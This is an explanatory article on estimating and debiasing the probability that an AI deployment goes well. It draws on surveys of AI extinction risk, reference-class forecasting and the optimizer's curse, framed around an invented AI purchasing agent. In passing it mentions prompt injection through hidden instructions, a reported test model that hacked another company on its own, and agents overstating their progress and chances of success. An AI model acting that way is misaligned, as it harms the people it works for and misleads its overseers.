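# Estimating the probability that an AI project turns out well, and correcting the estimate for bias

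## What a goodness estimate is and when it is biased

A goodness estimate is a prediction of how good the result of a plan will be. In AI safety, it is usually the probability that a project turns out well. Companies use such estimates to decide whether to release a system, and researchers argue over much broader ones about where the technology is heading. The estimates tend to be too high, often for reasons that people could have identified in advance. Someone who knows the reason can correct for it, at least roughly.

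In an invented example, a wholesale company plans to let an AI agent run its purchasing for a year. The agent will place orders, pay suppliers and answer their messages without an employee approving each step. The project's lead lists five ways this could go badly: the agent pays a fraudster, leaks confidential prices, damages the company's records, falls under an outsider's control through instructions hidden in a message, or acts beyond its permissions. She gives each a 1% chance. If the five are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.99⁵ = 0.951, so she tells the board that the project has a 95% chance of turning out well.

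The assumption of independence does little harm here. The result would be 95.0% if no two of the failures could happen in the same year, and 99% if all five always happened together. The probability can therefore be well below 95% only if the 1% figures are too small or the list is missing some failures. With 3% in place of 1%, for example, the result is 0.97⁵ = 0.86.

### Outcome, period and condition

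The lead has to define "turns out well" before anyone can judge whether 95% is too high. It could mean that no serious incident happens. "Serious" then needs a threshold, say a loss above $100,000, or two honest people may disagree a year later about how the project went. "Turns out well" could also require that the agent earn back its cost, which the list of failures does not cover. If the lead puts the chance of that at 80%, given a year without a serious incident, the probability that both conditions hold is 0.951 × 0.8 = 0.76.

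The estimate depends just as much on the period it covers. If the company keeps using the agent and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of no serious incident is 78% over five years and 61% over ten. A constant risk is doubtful, though, because the agent's maker may replace the underlying model every few months.

The estimate also depends on whether it is conditional on launching. Suppose the board is equally likely to cancel or approve the project, and the agent, if launched, would have a 90% chance of a year without incident. A cancelled project has no incidents, so the overall chance of no incident is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. To decide whether to launch, the board needs the 90% figure. From here on, the lead's 95% is the probability that no serious incident happens within twelve months if the company launches the agent.

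In public debate the same phrase can mean that advanced AI does not end in catastrophe. Researchers usually state the chance of the bad outcome, so the goodness estimate is 100% minus that figure. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One question set no limit on time or cause, another covered only a failure to control future AI systems, and the third covered only the next 100 years. The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the question without limits had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least one narrower question therefore had a higher median than the broad one, although a narrower event cannot be more probable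 than a broader event that includes it. Chance may have contributed to this, since different people answered each question. The medians imply goodness estimates of 90% or 95%, which look like the lead's figure but refer to the chance of avoiding extinction or similar disempowerment.

In the peer-reviewed version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the new median on the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Wording had a far larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give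 the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

Estimates from individuals and other groups are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three personal estimates while arguing that fears of extinction are exaggerated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 separate risks.

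| Who gave the estimate | Bad outcome | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in Klainerman | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in Klainerman | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, in Klainerman | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
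| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | Five years | Business as usual | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | The word "unimpeded" added to the question | 50.5% (mean) |

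Someone who thinks regulation or a slowdown is likely could consistently accept both Williams's 70% and Hubinger's "over 10%". The researchers who polled the audience name self-selection among attendees as one likely cause of its high figure, along with the added word and the two years of AI progress since the 2023 survey. A financial loss of $100 billion is also a much less severe outcome than extinction.

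These figures don't help the purchasing company much. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low. But CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that in July 2026 an AI model under test at OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, on its own. The lead would count an intrusion like that as a serious incident, but it was not a catastrophe by any definition in the rows above.

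### Bias, noise and calibration

Suppose ten projects each have an 80% chance of turning out well. An estimator who gives five of them 70% and the other five 90% is wrong by ten points every time, but her average is right because the errors cancel out. Such errors are noise. A colleague who gives all ten 92% has a bias of 12 points, and rating more projects the same way won't correct his average.

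Nobody can observe a project's true chance of turning out well, so people compare stated probabilities with how often projects turn out well. An estimator is calibrated if, at each probability she states, about that share of the projects turn out well. For example, of 200 projects she rates at 95%, about 190 should turn out well. The noisy estimator has no bias on average but is not calibrated, because the projects she rates at 90% and those she rates at 70% both turn out well 80% of the time.

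Corrections are easier to make in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p).

| Probability | Odds of success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Raising an estimate from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of failure to a fifth and adds 1.65 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 54%, also four points, adds only 0.16. A correction that divides the odds by four subtracts 1.39 from the log-odds, which lowers 95% to 83% and 60% to 27%. No such shift can push a probability below 0 or above 1. The midpoint of 95% and 60% also depends on the scale. It is 77.5% when averaging probabilities and 84% when averaging log-odds.

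Suppose a second manager had put the company's chance of a year without incident at 70%, against the lead's 95%. A year without incident is 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 times as probable under the lead's estimate as under the manager's, so after such a year a board member who had trusted the two equally should give the lead's figure a probability of 58%. An incident would be stronger evidence (0.05 against 0.30) and would lower the probability from 50% to 14%. It would not refute the lead's estimate, since one in twenty projects with a true 95% chance of success fails.

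Even a long record may not reveal that a project lead is overconfident. If a calibrated lead gave 95% to twenty independent projects, four or more of them would fail less than 2% of the time, so four failures would be strong evidence that she was overconfident. But if the true success rate were 80%, four or more would fail only 59% of the time, so the record would often miss her overconfidence. Few people lead even twenty year-long projects. Some warnings can't be scored this way at all because they give neither a probability nor a date. For example, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

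A long record is easy to collect for AI agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, each a repair or extension of existing software. A second agent built on the same model then read the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct, without access to the test results. In one case, four estimates made before, during and after the work were 72%, 78%, 92% and 85%, and the code failed. This case alone doesn't show that the estimates were biased, since about one in seven calibrated estimates of 85% ends in failure. The averages over all 100 tasks give stronger evidence about bias.

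| Model | Mean estimate after the work | Actual success rate | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 | 2.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 | 1.44 |

With 100 tasks, chance typically moves a success rate by four or five points, so these gaps are bias. They may be larger or smaller on other work, because these tasks were hard, newer models have since replaced all three, and an agent that succeeds nine times in ten can overestimate its success rate by at most ten points.

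Kaddour and colleagues also corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a logistic curve to the estimates and results. This reduced the average gap between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the original estimates were higher for a success than for a failure only 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Rescaling does not change that ranking, so the corrected estimates were no better at distinguishing code that would fail from code that would succeed.

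This kind of overconfidence can arise when an agent mistakes its own activity for progress. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research problems, describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline method. The agent made optimistic remarks after changing code and starting new jobs, without first checking its results. Many other runs showed milder versions of this pattern.

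The lead's project has no such record, and the catastrophe estimates cannot have one in time. In these cases, the only reason to call an estimate biased is a known mechanism that pushes estimates in one direction.

### Origin of the term

The word "goodness" in this sense comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on making advanced AI safe. In *Goodness estimate biaser*, a page for the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) named mechanisms of this kind. A goodness estimate biaser is a system setup or phenomenon that seems foreseeably likely to make the actual goodness of an AI's plan systematically lower than the AI's own estimate. Because the bias is foreseeable, a designer can expect the shortfall before seeing any outcome.

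The definition concerns the AI's estimate. If the purchasing agent rates several possible orders and places the one it rates highest, its rating of that order is the estimate Yudkowsky meant. The main subject here is estimates like the lead's 95%, which is a person's estimate of the whole project. One estimate can be wrong when the other isn't, since an agent may overrate its orders while a cautious lead allows for that. But in both cases, a person or program judges a plan using the same evidence that shaped it.

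Yudkowsky's simplest example comes from machine learning. A program learns from training data, and its developers then test it on data it has not seen. Part of what it learned is noise that will not recur in the test data, so the developers can know before running the test that the training score is too high. For example, a program that learns to "predict" ten coin tosses by memorising them scores 100% on those ten and, on average, 50% on the next ten.

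The agent's pass rate on the lead's own team's trials is like a training score. If the team adjusted the agent until it passed those trials, the pass rate overstates how well the agent will do with suppliers it has never dealt with. Fresh trials that played no part in the adjustments would remove this bias, provided they resemble the real work. But if the lead wrote down her five figures of 1% before any trial and never revised them, this bias doesn't affect them, and a critic needs another reason to call them too low.

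Yudkowsky offers several such reasons, including the optimizer's curse, which makes the plan that looks best of several likely to turn out worse than expected, and the tendency of problems to return in another form after they are patched. He presents these as alleged difficulties for AI systems and argues for them without measurements. We would need evidence to know how far each one should lower an estimate like 95%.

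The corrections below are in the order the lead could make them. She starts with how comparable projects turned out, then adjusts for having chosen the plan that looked best. Next she considers the failures her team has already fixed, those that would appear only late, and the kinds nobody has listed. Finally she combines the parts into one probability, asks someone else to check it, and tracks how her estimates compare with what happens.

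## Starting from how comparable projects turned out

The lead reached her 95% by imagining five ways her project could fail and judging each one unlikely. An estimate like hers, based on the details of the project, takes the inside view. The outside view starts from how a group of comparable projects turned out. That group is the reference class, and the share of it that turned out well is the base rate.

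People who take the inside view tend to be too optimistic, even when they know how badly similar projects have gone. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman's work on a new school curriculum in Israel. Each team member wrote down how long the project would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. He thought his current team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

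The expert already knew this history when he wrote down his first estimate, but he didn't use it until someone asked.

### Three causes of optimism

An estimate can be too optimistic because the estimator planned for the best case, wanted the project to succeed, or overstated its chances in order to get it approved.

Someone who plans for the best case works out the steps to success and leaves out what might interrupt them. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found this habit in students. The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were working on a thesis and asked when they would submit it, when they would submit it if everything went as well as possible, and when they would if everything went as poorly as possible.

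| Question | Average prediction | Students who finished by their predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The 33 students who finished before the records ended took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than they had predicted. Fewer than half of the whole group met even their worst-case date. The predictions were still informative, because students who predicted a later date tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). Adding three weeks to every estimate would have removed nearly all the average bias without changing that correlation.

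In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up and 1% were about past problems. The purchasing lead did better, because she at least listed five failures, but she can't learn from her list how often such failures happen to other companies.

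Wishful thinking is harder to isolate. When students explained why an earlier project had run late, they gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own lateness than for a friend's. Wishful thinking might well explain this, but the students chose which occasions to describe and may have picked real exceptions. Flyvbjerg describes a group of new college students who expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and that group's ratings were 20% lower. Both groups knew the scores, so at least part of the optimism came from not thinking about them.

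Flyvbjerg uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for managers deliberately overstating benefits and understating costs so that their own project gets funded. He expects this most where competition for funds is strong. Strategic misrepresentation can't explain much of the optimism that Buehler and colleagues found in students. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing a school project by the date they gave, and 37% of them did. The researchers told some students in advance that the study was about the accuracy of predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest.

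Honest and dishonest optimism are harder to tell apart in a company. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) describes a grey area in which people could check whether a forecast is too optimistic but choose not to, because they assume optimistic forecasts are more likely to win approval.

The board needs to know whether a lead's estimate is too optimistic because she never looked at comparable projects or because she wants approval. Data on comparable projects can correct the first problem, but a lead who wants approval can pick a flattering set of projects to compare hers with. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view avoids both kinds of bias because nobody has to judge their own abilities, but somebody still has to choose the reference class. The board would do well to give that job to someone who gains nothing from a launch.

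### Costs and benefits of past projects

Large construction projects have the best records of estimates and outcomes. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investment projects in 104 countries. After adjusting for inflation, roads cost on average 24% more than estimated, rail projects 40% more, and dams 85% more. Rail projects also carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast. These errors were bias rather than noise, since average costs exceeded the estimates for all eight types of project and the gap did not shrink over the 86 years of data.

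Forecasts of benefits were much better than forecasts of costs. Across all types, projects delivered 94% of the predicted benefits on average, although the samples were small for most types. Flyvbjerg and Bester think the true cost overruns are larger than the ones they measured, because owners of badly run projects often withhold data. They also point out that governments tend to build the projects with the most favorable estimates. This selection would produce overruns among finished projects even if every estimate were honest and unbiased.

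IT projects resemble the purchasing agent more closely, and their record is different. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares the estimated and actual costs of 4,677 IT projects. The median project cost what its managers had planned, but on average projects cost 1.8 times as much as planned. According to *Author's clarification* (2023), a correction to the paper, 1,870 projects (40%) went over budget and 495 (11%) cost more than double their budget. The most extreme overrun was on a small job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

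A few IT projects go so far over budget that a manager's cost estimate can be right for the typical project but far too low on average. The lead should expect a similar pattern. A year without a serious incident is the most likely outcome whether its probability is 95% or 70%, so she can't tell which figure is right just from knowing that most such projects avoid serious incidents.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part spreads to others. They simulated projects with 300 components and got a similar pattern of many small overruns and a few enormous ones. The simulation is weak evidence for this explanation, because they gave two of the components a very large number of connections from the start. Still, the purchasing agent is connected to payments, messages and company records,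 so one bad instruction could affect all of them.

The IT record probably overstates how well IT projects turn out. It leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Experienced professionals can also misjudge a tool after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose whether to use it, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with the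 models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results come to the following.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

So the developers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had, on average, slowed them down. One reason may be that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a developer never sees how long the task would have taken the other way.

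Outside experts did worse, even though none of their own work was at stake. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI tools gave speedups of 21% and 56%, and anyone who took those experiments as a reference class would also have predicted a speedup. The experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, while the trial used large, mature projects that the developers knew well. An outside view can therefore be as wrong as an inside view if it relies on the wrong reference class.

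The slowdown is out of date as a description of AI tools. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those in the study said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

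An outside reanalysis is consistent with METR's suspicion. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot. If AI really does speed up those tasks more, withholding them from the experiment makes the measured speedup too small.

The 2025 comparison of what developers believed with what was measured still holds for the developers and tools in that trial. But the second experiment shows that the direction of an effect can change within a year, so a base rate from AI projects goes out of date much faster than one from roads or dams.

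The trial measured how much developers misjudged their speed, but nobody asked them how likely their code was to cause harm. If the purchasing company made the same mistake about speed, it would overestimate the agent's chance of earning back its cost. The lead's 95% isn't an estimate of that chance, so she can't use any number from the trial to correct it. The trial does give her a reason to distrust the impression that a tool is working well when nobody has checked that impression against a measurement. She'll have few such checks on safety, because serious incidents are rare.

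### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. She then learns how those projects turned out and places the new project within that range of outcomes. She doesn't try to predict the events that will help or hinder it.

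In 2004 the British transport department and the Treasury decided to use the method for large transport projects. In the data Flyvbjerg reports, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average and roads 20.4% more. A planner who corrected for the average would raise a budget of £100 million to about £145 million for a railway and £120 million for a road. The lead's question has a yes-or-no answer, so she needs only one number, the share of projects in the class that went a year without a serious incident.

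She may then adjust that share if her own project differs from the rest. Optimism can return here, because almost every team can name some way in which it is better than others. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) mentions adjustments for a team's capability and calls them subjective, since nobody can test them at the planning stage. A sensible rule is to adjust only for differences that she can document and that affected outcomes within the class. For example, to adjust for a control on payments, she should show that companies with that control had fewer incidents than companies without it.

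*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a five-step version in which the forecaster also estimates intuitively where the project belongs in the reference class. That estimate will probably be too optimistic, so she has to move it toward the class average. How far depends on the estimate's reliability, which the next correction covers.

Buehler and colleagues tested whether thinking about the past removes the bias. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described how that could happen.

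| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29.3% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38.1% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60.0% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past did little unless the students also applied it to the new assignment. In the group that did so the bias disappeared, but single predictions were no more accurate than before. Some students had become too pessimistic, and they balanced the ones who were still too optimistic. The past wasn't a perfect guide either. The students remembered usually finishing about one day before a deadline, but finished this assignment much earlier than that. If they had copied their history exactly, they would have been too pessimistic. (People who predicted when another student would finish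 made this mistake.)

A base rate can therefore correct a bias even if it doesn't show which of several projects will fail. This is still useful to the lead, because the board wants to know whether 95% is too high.

### Choosing the class for an AI project

The purchasing project belongs to many classes. It is a software project, a use of one laboratory's AI model and, if nobody has let an agent pay suppliers unsupervised before, a first use of a technology that can do harm. Each class has a different base rate, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

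Software projects have the most data. Of the 4,677 IT projects, 60% stayed within budget and 89% cost no more than double their budget. The two figures differ only in what counts as turning out well. Both leave out cancelled projects. If one project in ten had been cancelled and counted as a failure, the figures would fall to 54% and 80%. A larger problem is that neither figure measures what the lead wants to know, because an IT project can stay within budget and still leak confidential prices.

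Earlier releases by the laboratory that makes the agent are closer in technology, but there are few of them. Suppose the laboratory has released eight models, and five went a year without causing a serious incident at any customer. The base rate of success is 63%, but with only eight releases the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 91%. Suppose also that each release had 1,000 customers, and each of the three bad releases caused serious incidents at ten of them. Then 30 of 8,000 customers had an incident, so the base rate of success for a single customer is 99.6%. The laboratory needs the rate per release because it is responsible for all its customers, while the purchasing company needs the rate per customer, preferably for customers who gave the agent as much freedom as the company plans to.

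For a project that worries people, the lead might choose first uses of hazardous technologies as the comparison. She would have to compile the list herself, and she could miss some successes because disasters are easier to remember. Suppose, again with invented counts, that she thought of ten first uses and four had a serious accident within a year. The base rate of success would be 60%. If someone then reminded her of ten more without a serious accident in the first year, it would rise to 80%.

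Real data on hazardous technology are easier to find for costs than for accidents. In a newsletter summary of research on overruns, Percival reports that 97% of nuclear power projects and every Olympic Games the researchers studied went over budget. But a cost overrun isn't an accident, and most nuclear plants are not the first of their kind.

| Reference class | What counts as turning out well | Base rate | Origin |
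|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects | Within budget | 60% | Measured |
| IT projects | No more than double the budget | 89% | Measured |
| Nuclear power projects | Within budget | 3% | Measured |
| Releases by the agent's maker | No serious incident at any customer | 63% | Invented |
| Customers of those releases | No serious incident at that customer | 99.6% | Invented |
| First uses of a hazardous technology | No serious accident in the first year | 60% or 80% | Invented |

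The rates range from 3% to 99.6%, so a lead who chose the class after seeing them could defend almost any estimate. She should first match the class to the outcome she is estimating, which excludes every row about budgets. Then she should match the unit (one company), the period (a year) and the agent's powers, and write down her choice before she counts anything. If two classes still seem equally good, she should show the board both rates.

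### Failure rates quoted second-hand

A failure rate borrowed from an article, rather than counted from comparable projects, can be wrong. For example, *Flyvbjerg* (Jensen, 2022), a news item from the IT University of Copenhagen, states that 45% of all large IT projects have cost overruns. In the paper that the item announces, by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 45% is instead the average size of the overrun on large IT projects, a figure from an earlier study by the consultancy McKinsey and the University of Oxford.

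These quantities can be far apart. If nine projects in ten finished exactly on budget and the tenth cost 5.5 times its budget, the average overrun would be 45% but only 10% of the projects would have gone over. It is a coincidence that the news item's 45% is close to the 40% that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in their own data.

Readers could easily misuse the paper's figure of 26.5% for projects that cost more than double their budget. According to the 2023 correction, this is 495 of the 1,870 projects that went over budget. Those 495 are 10.6% of all 4,677 projects.

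The lead has to apply the same checks to a failure rate for AI projects, and also check what "failure" means. It could mean that a company abandoned the project, that the project lost money or that it caused harm. A company may abandon a trial before any supplier is paid, so abandonment can't count as a serious incident in the lead's sense. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested failed on most of their tasks, but that failure rate is of little use for predicting how a year of purchasing will go. The agents were doing single programming tasks, and a company could catch most bad code by testing it before use.

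### Projects without precedent

A critic may object that no reference class fits a truly new project. Flyvbjerg partly concedes this, writing that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends the outside view only for someone "doing something broadly similar" to earlier projects.

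One reply is that planners overestimate how new their projects are. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) calls this uniqueness bias and traces it to the non-standard technology and designs that new projects often use. It also reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others, and attributes this to a failure to learn from other projects. Some of those projects may also have really been unusual, and therefore harder. Either way, a lead who calls her project unique has given the board no reason to expect better than the base rate.

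New projects also have parts that resemble earlier work. Fraudsters tricked purchasing departments into paying false invoices long before AI agents existed, and companies have records of what that cost them. The lead could take a base rate for this failure from ordinary purchasing and use her own judgement for the new parts, such as hidden instructions in a supplier's message. Flyvbjerg adds that most projects are new only to the people who run them. He thinks the outside view helps them most, because people are most optimistic about work they have never done.

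These replies are much weaker for the risk of extinction. Suppose someone lists thirty earlier technologies, none of which caused a global catastrophe. Even if AI belonged in that class, the record couldn't rule out a risk of nearly 10%, because if each technology had a 9.5% risk, all thirty would still avoid catastrophe 5% of the time. So the list is compatible with the medians of 5% and 10% that AI researchers gave in the surveys, and with much lower figures. And those who fear extinction from AI usually argue that it differs from earlier technologies in the ways that matter. If they're right, the list is even weaker evidence. The outside view therefore contributes little, and the disagreement has to be settled by arguments about how AI systems work.

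### A base rate for the purchasing agent

The purchasing project is more ordinary than that. Suppose the lead finds twenty companies of similar size that let an AI agent pay suppliers for a year without anyone approving each payment, and fourteen had no serious incident. That gives a base rate of 70%, though these numbers are invented.

The lead points out that her company will confirm every new bank account by telephone. She checks the twenty companies and finds that ten of them did the same. Seven of those ten had a year without incident, and so did seven of the other ten. The control may still help somewhat, because twenty companies are too few to rule that out, but she has no documented reason to adjust the base rate, so she leaves it at 70%.

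Twenty companies are a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the 70% estimate runs from 46% to 88%. If the true rate were 95%, six or more of the twenty companies would have incidents in only about one in 3,000 such samples. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between 70% and 95%, and a biased sample is a better one. Some companies may have kept quiet about their incidents, which would make 70% too high, or the lead may have heard of some companies only because their incidents made the news, which would make it too low.

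In log-odds, 70% is 0.85 and the lead's 95% is 2.94. To reach 70% with only the five failures on her list, she would have to give each a chance of about 7% instead of 1%. She may have good reasons for a figure between 70% and 95%, since she knows things about her project that she couldn't learn from the twenty companies.

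## Correcting for having chosen the plan that looked best

The lead's 95% can be too high even if she has no tendency to optimism. Suppose she compared several purchasing agents from different makers, estimated each one's chance of a year without a serious incident, and took the agent with the highest estimate to the board. Every estimate contains some error, and an agent is more likely to rank first if she overestimated its chance, so the highest estimate will on average be too high.

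Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. Each bidder is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little, but the winner probably bid too much. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) described the same effect in decisions and gave it that name.

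### The size of the overestimate

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, works through Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options all have a true value of 0, and an analyst's estimates of them are independent and normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below some number v only if all three are, which has probability F(v)³, where F(v) is the probability that a single estimate is below v. The highest estimate therefore averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Since every option is actually worth 0, an analyst who picks the one with the highest estimate overestimates its value by about 0.85 on average.

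| Number of options, all equally good | Average overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the overestimate is about two standard deviations.

Suppose every agent the lead looked at has a true chance of 80%, which is 1.39 in log-odds, and her estimates have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale. The highest of three estimates would average 2.24, or 90%. The highest of ten would average 2.93, or 95%. So she could have arrived at her figure by taking the highest of ten unbiased estimates.

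The overestimate doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option wasn't selected for its estimate, so its overestimate averages zero. The chosen option's average overestimate therefore can't be below zero.

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is clearly better than the rest, the analyst will usually pick it whatever the errors are, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values to calculate how fast the overestimate shrinks as the spacing grows, but their simulation contained an error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures.

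| Distance between true values | Overestimate as first printed | Corrected overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the true values are one standard deviation apart, someone using the first table would correct their estimate by less than half the amount needed. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures twelve years after the table was corrected.

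The curse is smaller when the estimates share the same errors. Take two equally good options, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst then picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them adds no bias. The lead probably rated every agent using the same guess about how often fraudsters would target her company. An error in that guess can't affect which agent comes first, but it remains in her final figure.

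The winner's curse can also affect a single plan if it goes ahead only when its estimate is good enough. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the example of a harmful change whose true effect is below zero by one standard deviation of the test's noise. A team that accepts the change only when a test shows an improvement will accept it 16% of the time, and in those cases the test result will be too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Similarly, a board that approves only projects with high estimates tends to approve those whose estimates are too high.

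### Why noisy estimates win too often

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which some estimates are much noisier than others. Ten boxes of coins are each labelled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. The first label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60, but all nine boxes with noisy labels hold 45 coins.

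None of those nine labels was biased. The box marked 60 ranked above the better box because its label could be off by a lot, and with nine such boxes, one label was likely to be far too high. If the lead compares an agent that many companies have used for a year with several that nobody has used, the untried agents have the same advantage.

### Moving the estimate toward the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what one would have expected before making it. This is shrinkage. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the formula is

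corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean,

where w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

The prior mean is the average true value of plans like this one, and the prior variance measures how much their true values differ. The noise variance measures how far an estimate typically falls from its plan's true value. If plans differ a lot and estimates are precise, w is close to 1 and the correction barely changes the estimate. If plans are similar and estimates are rough, w is close to 0 and the corrected estimate is close to the prior mean.

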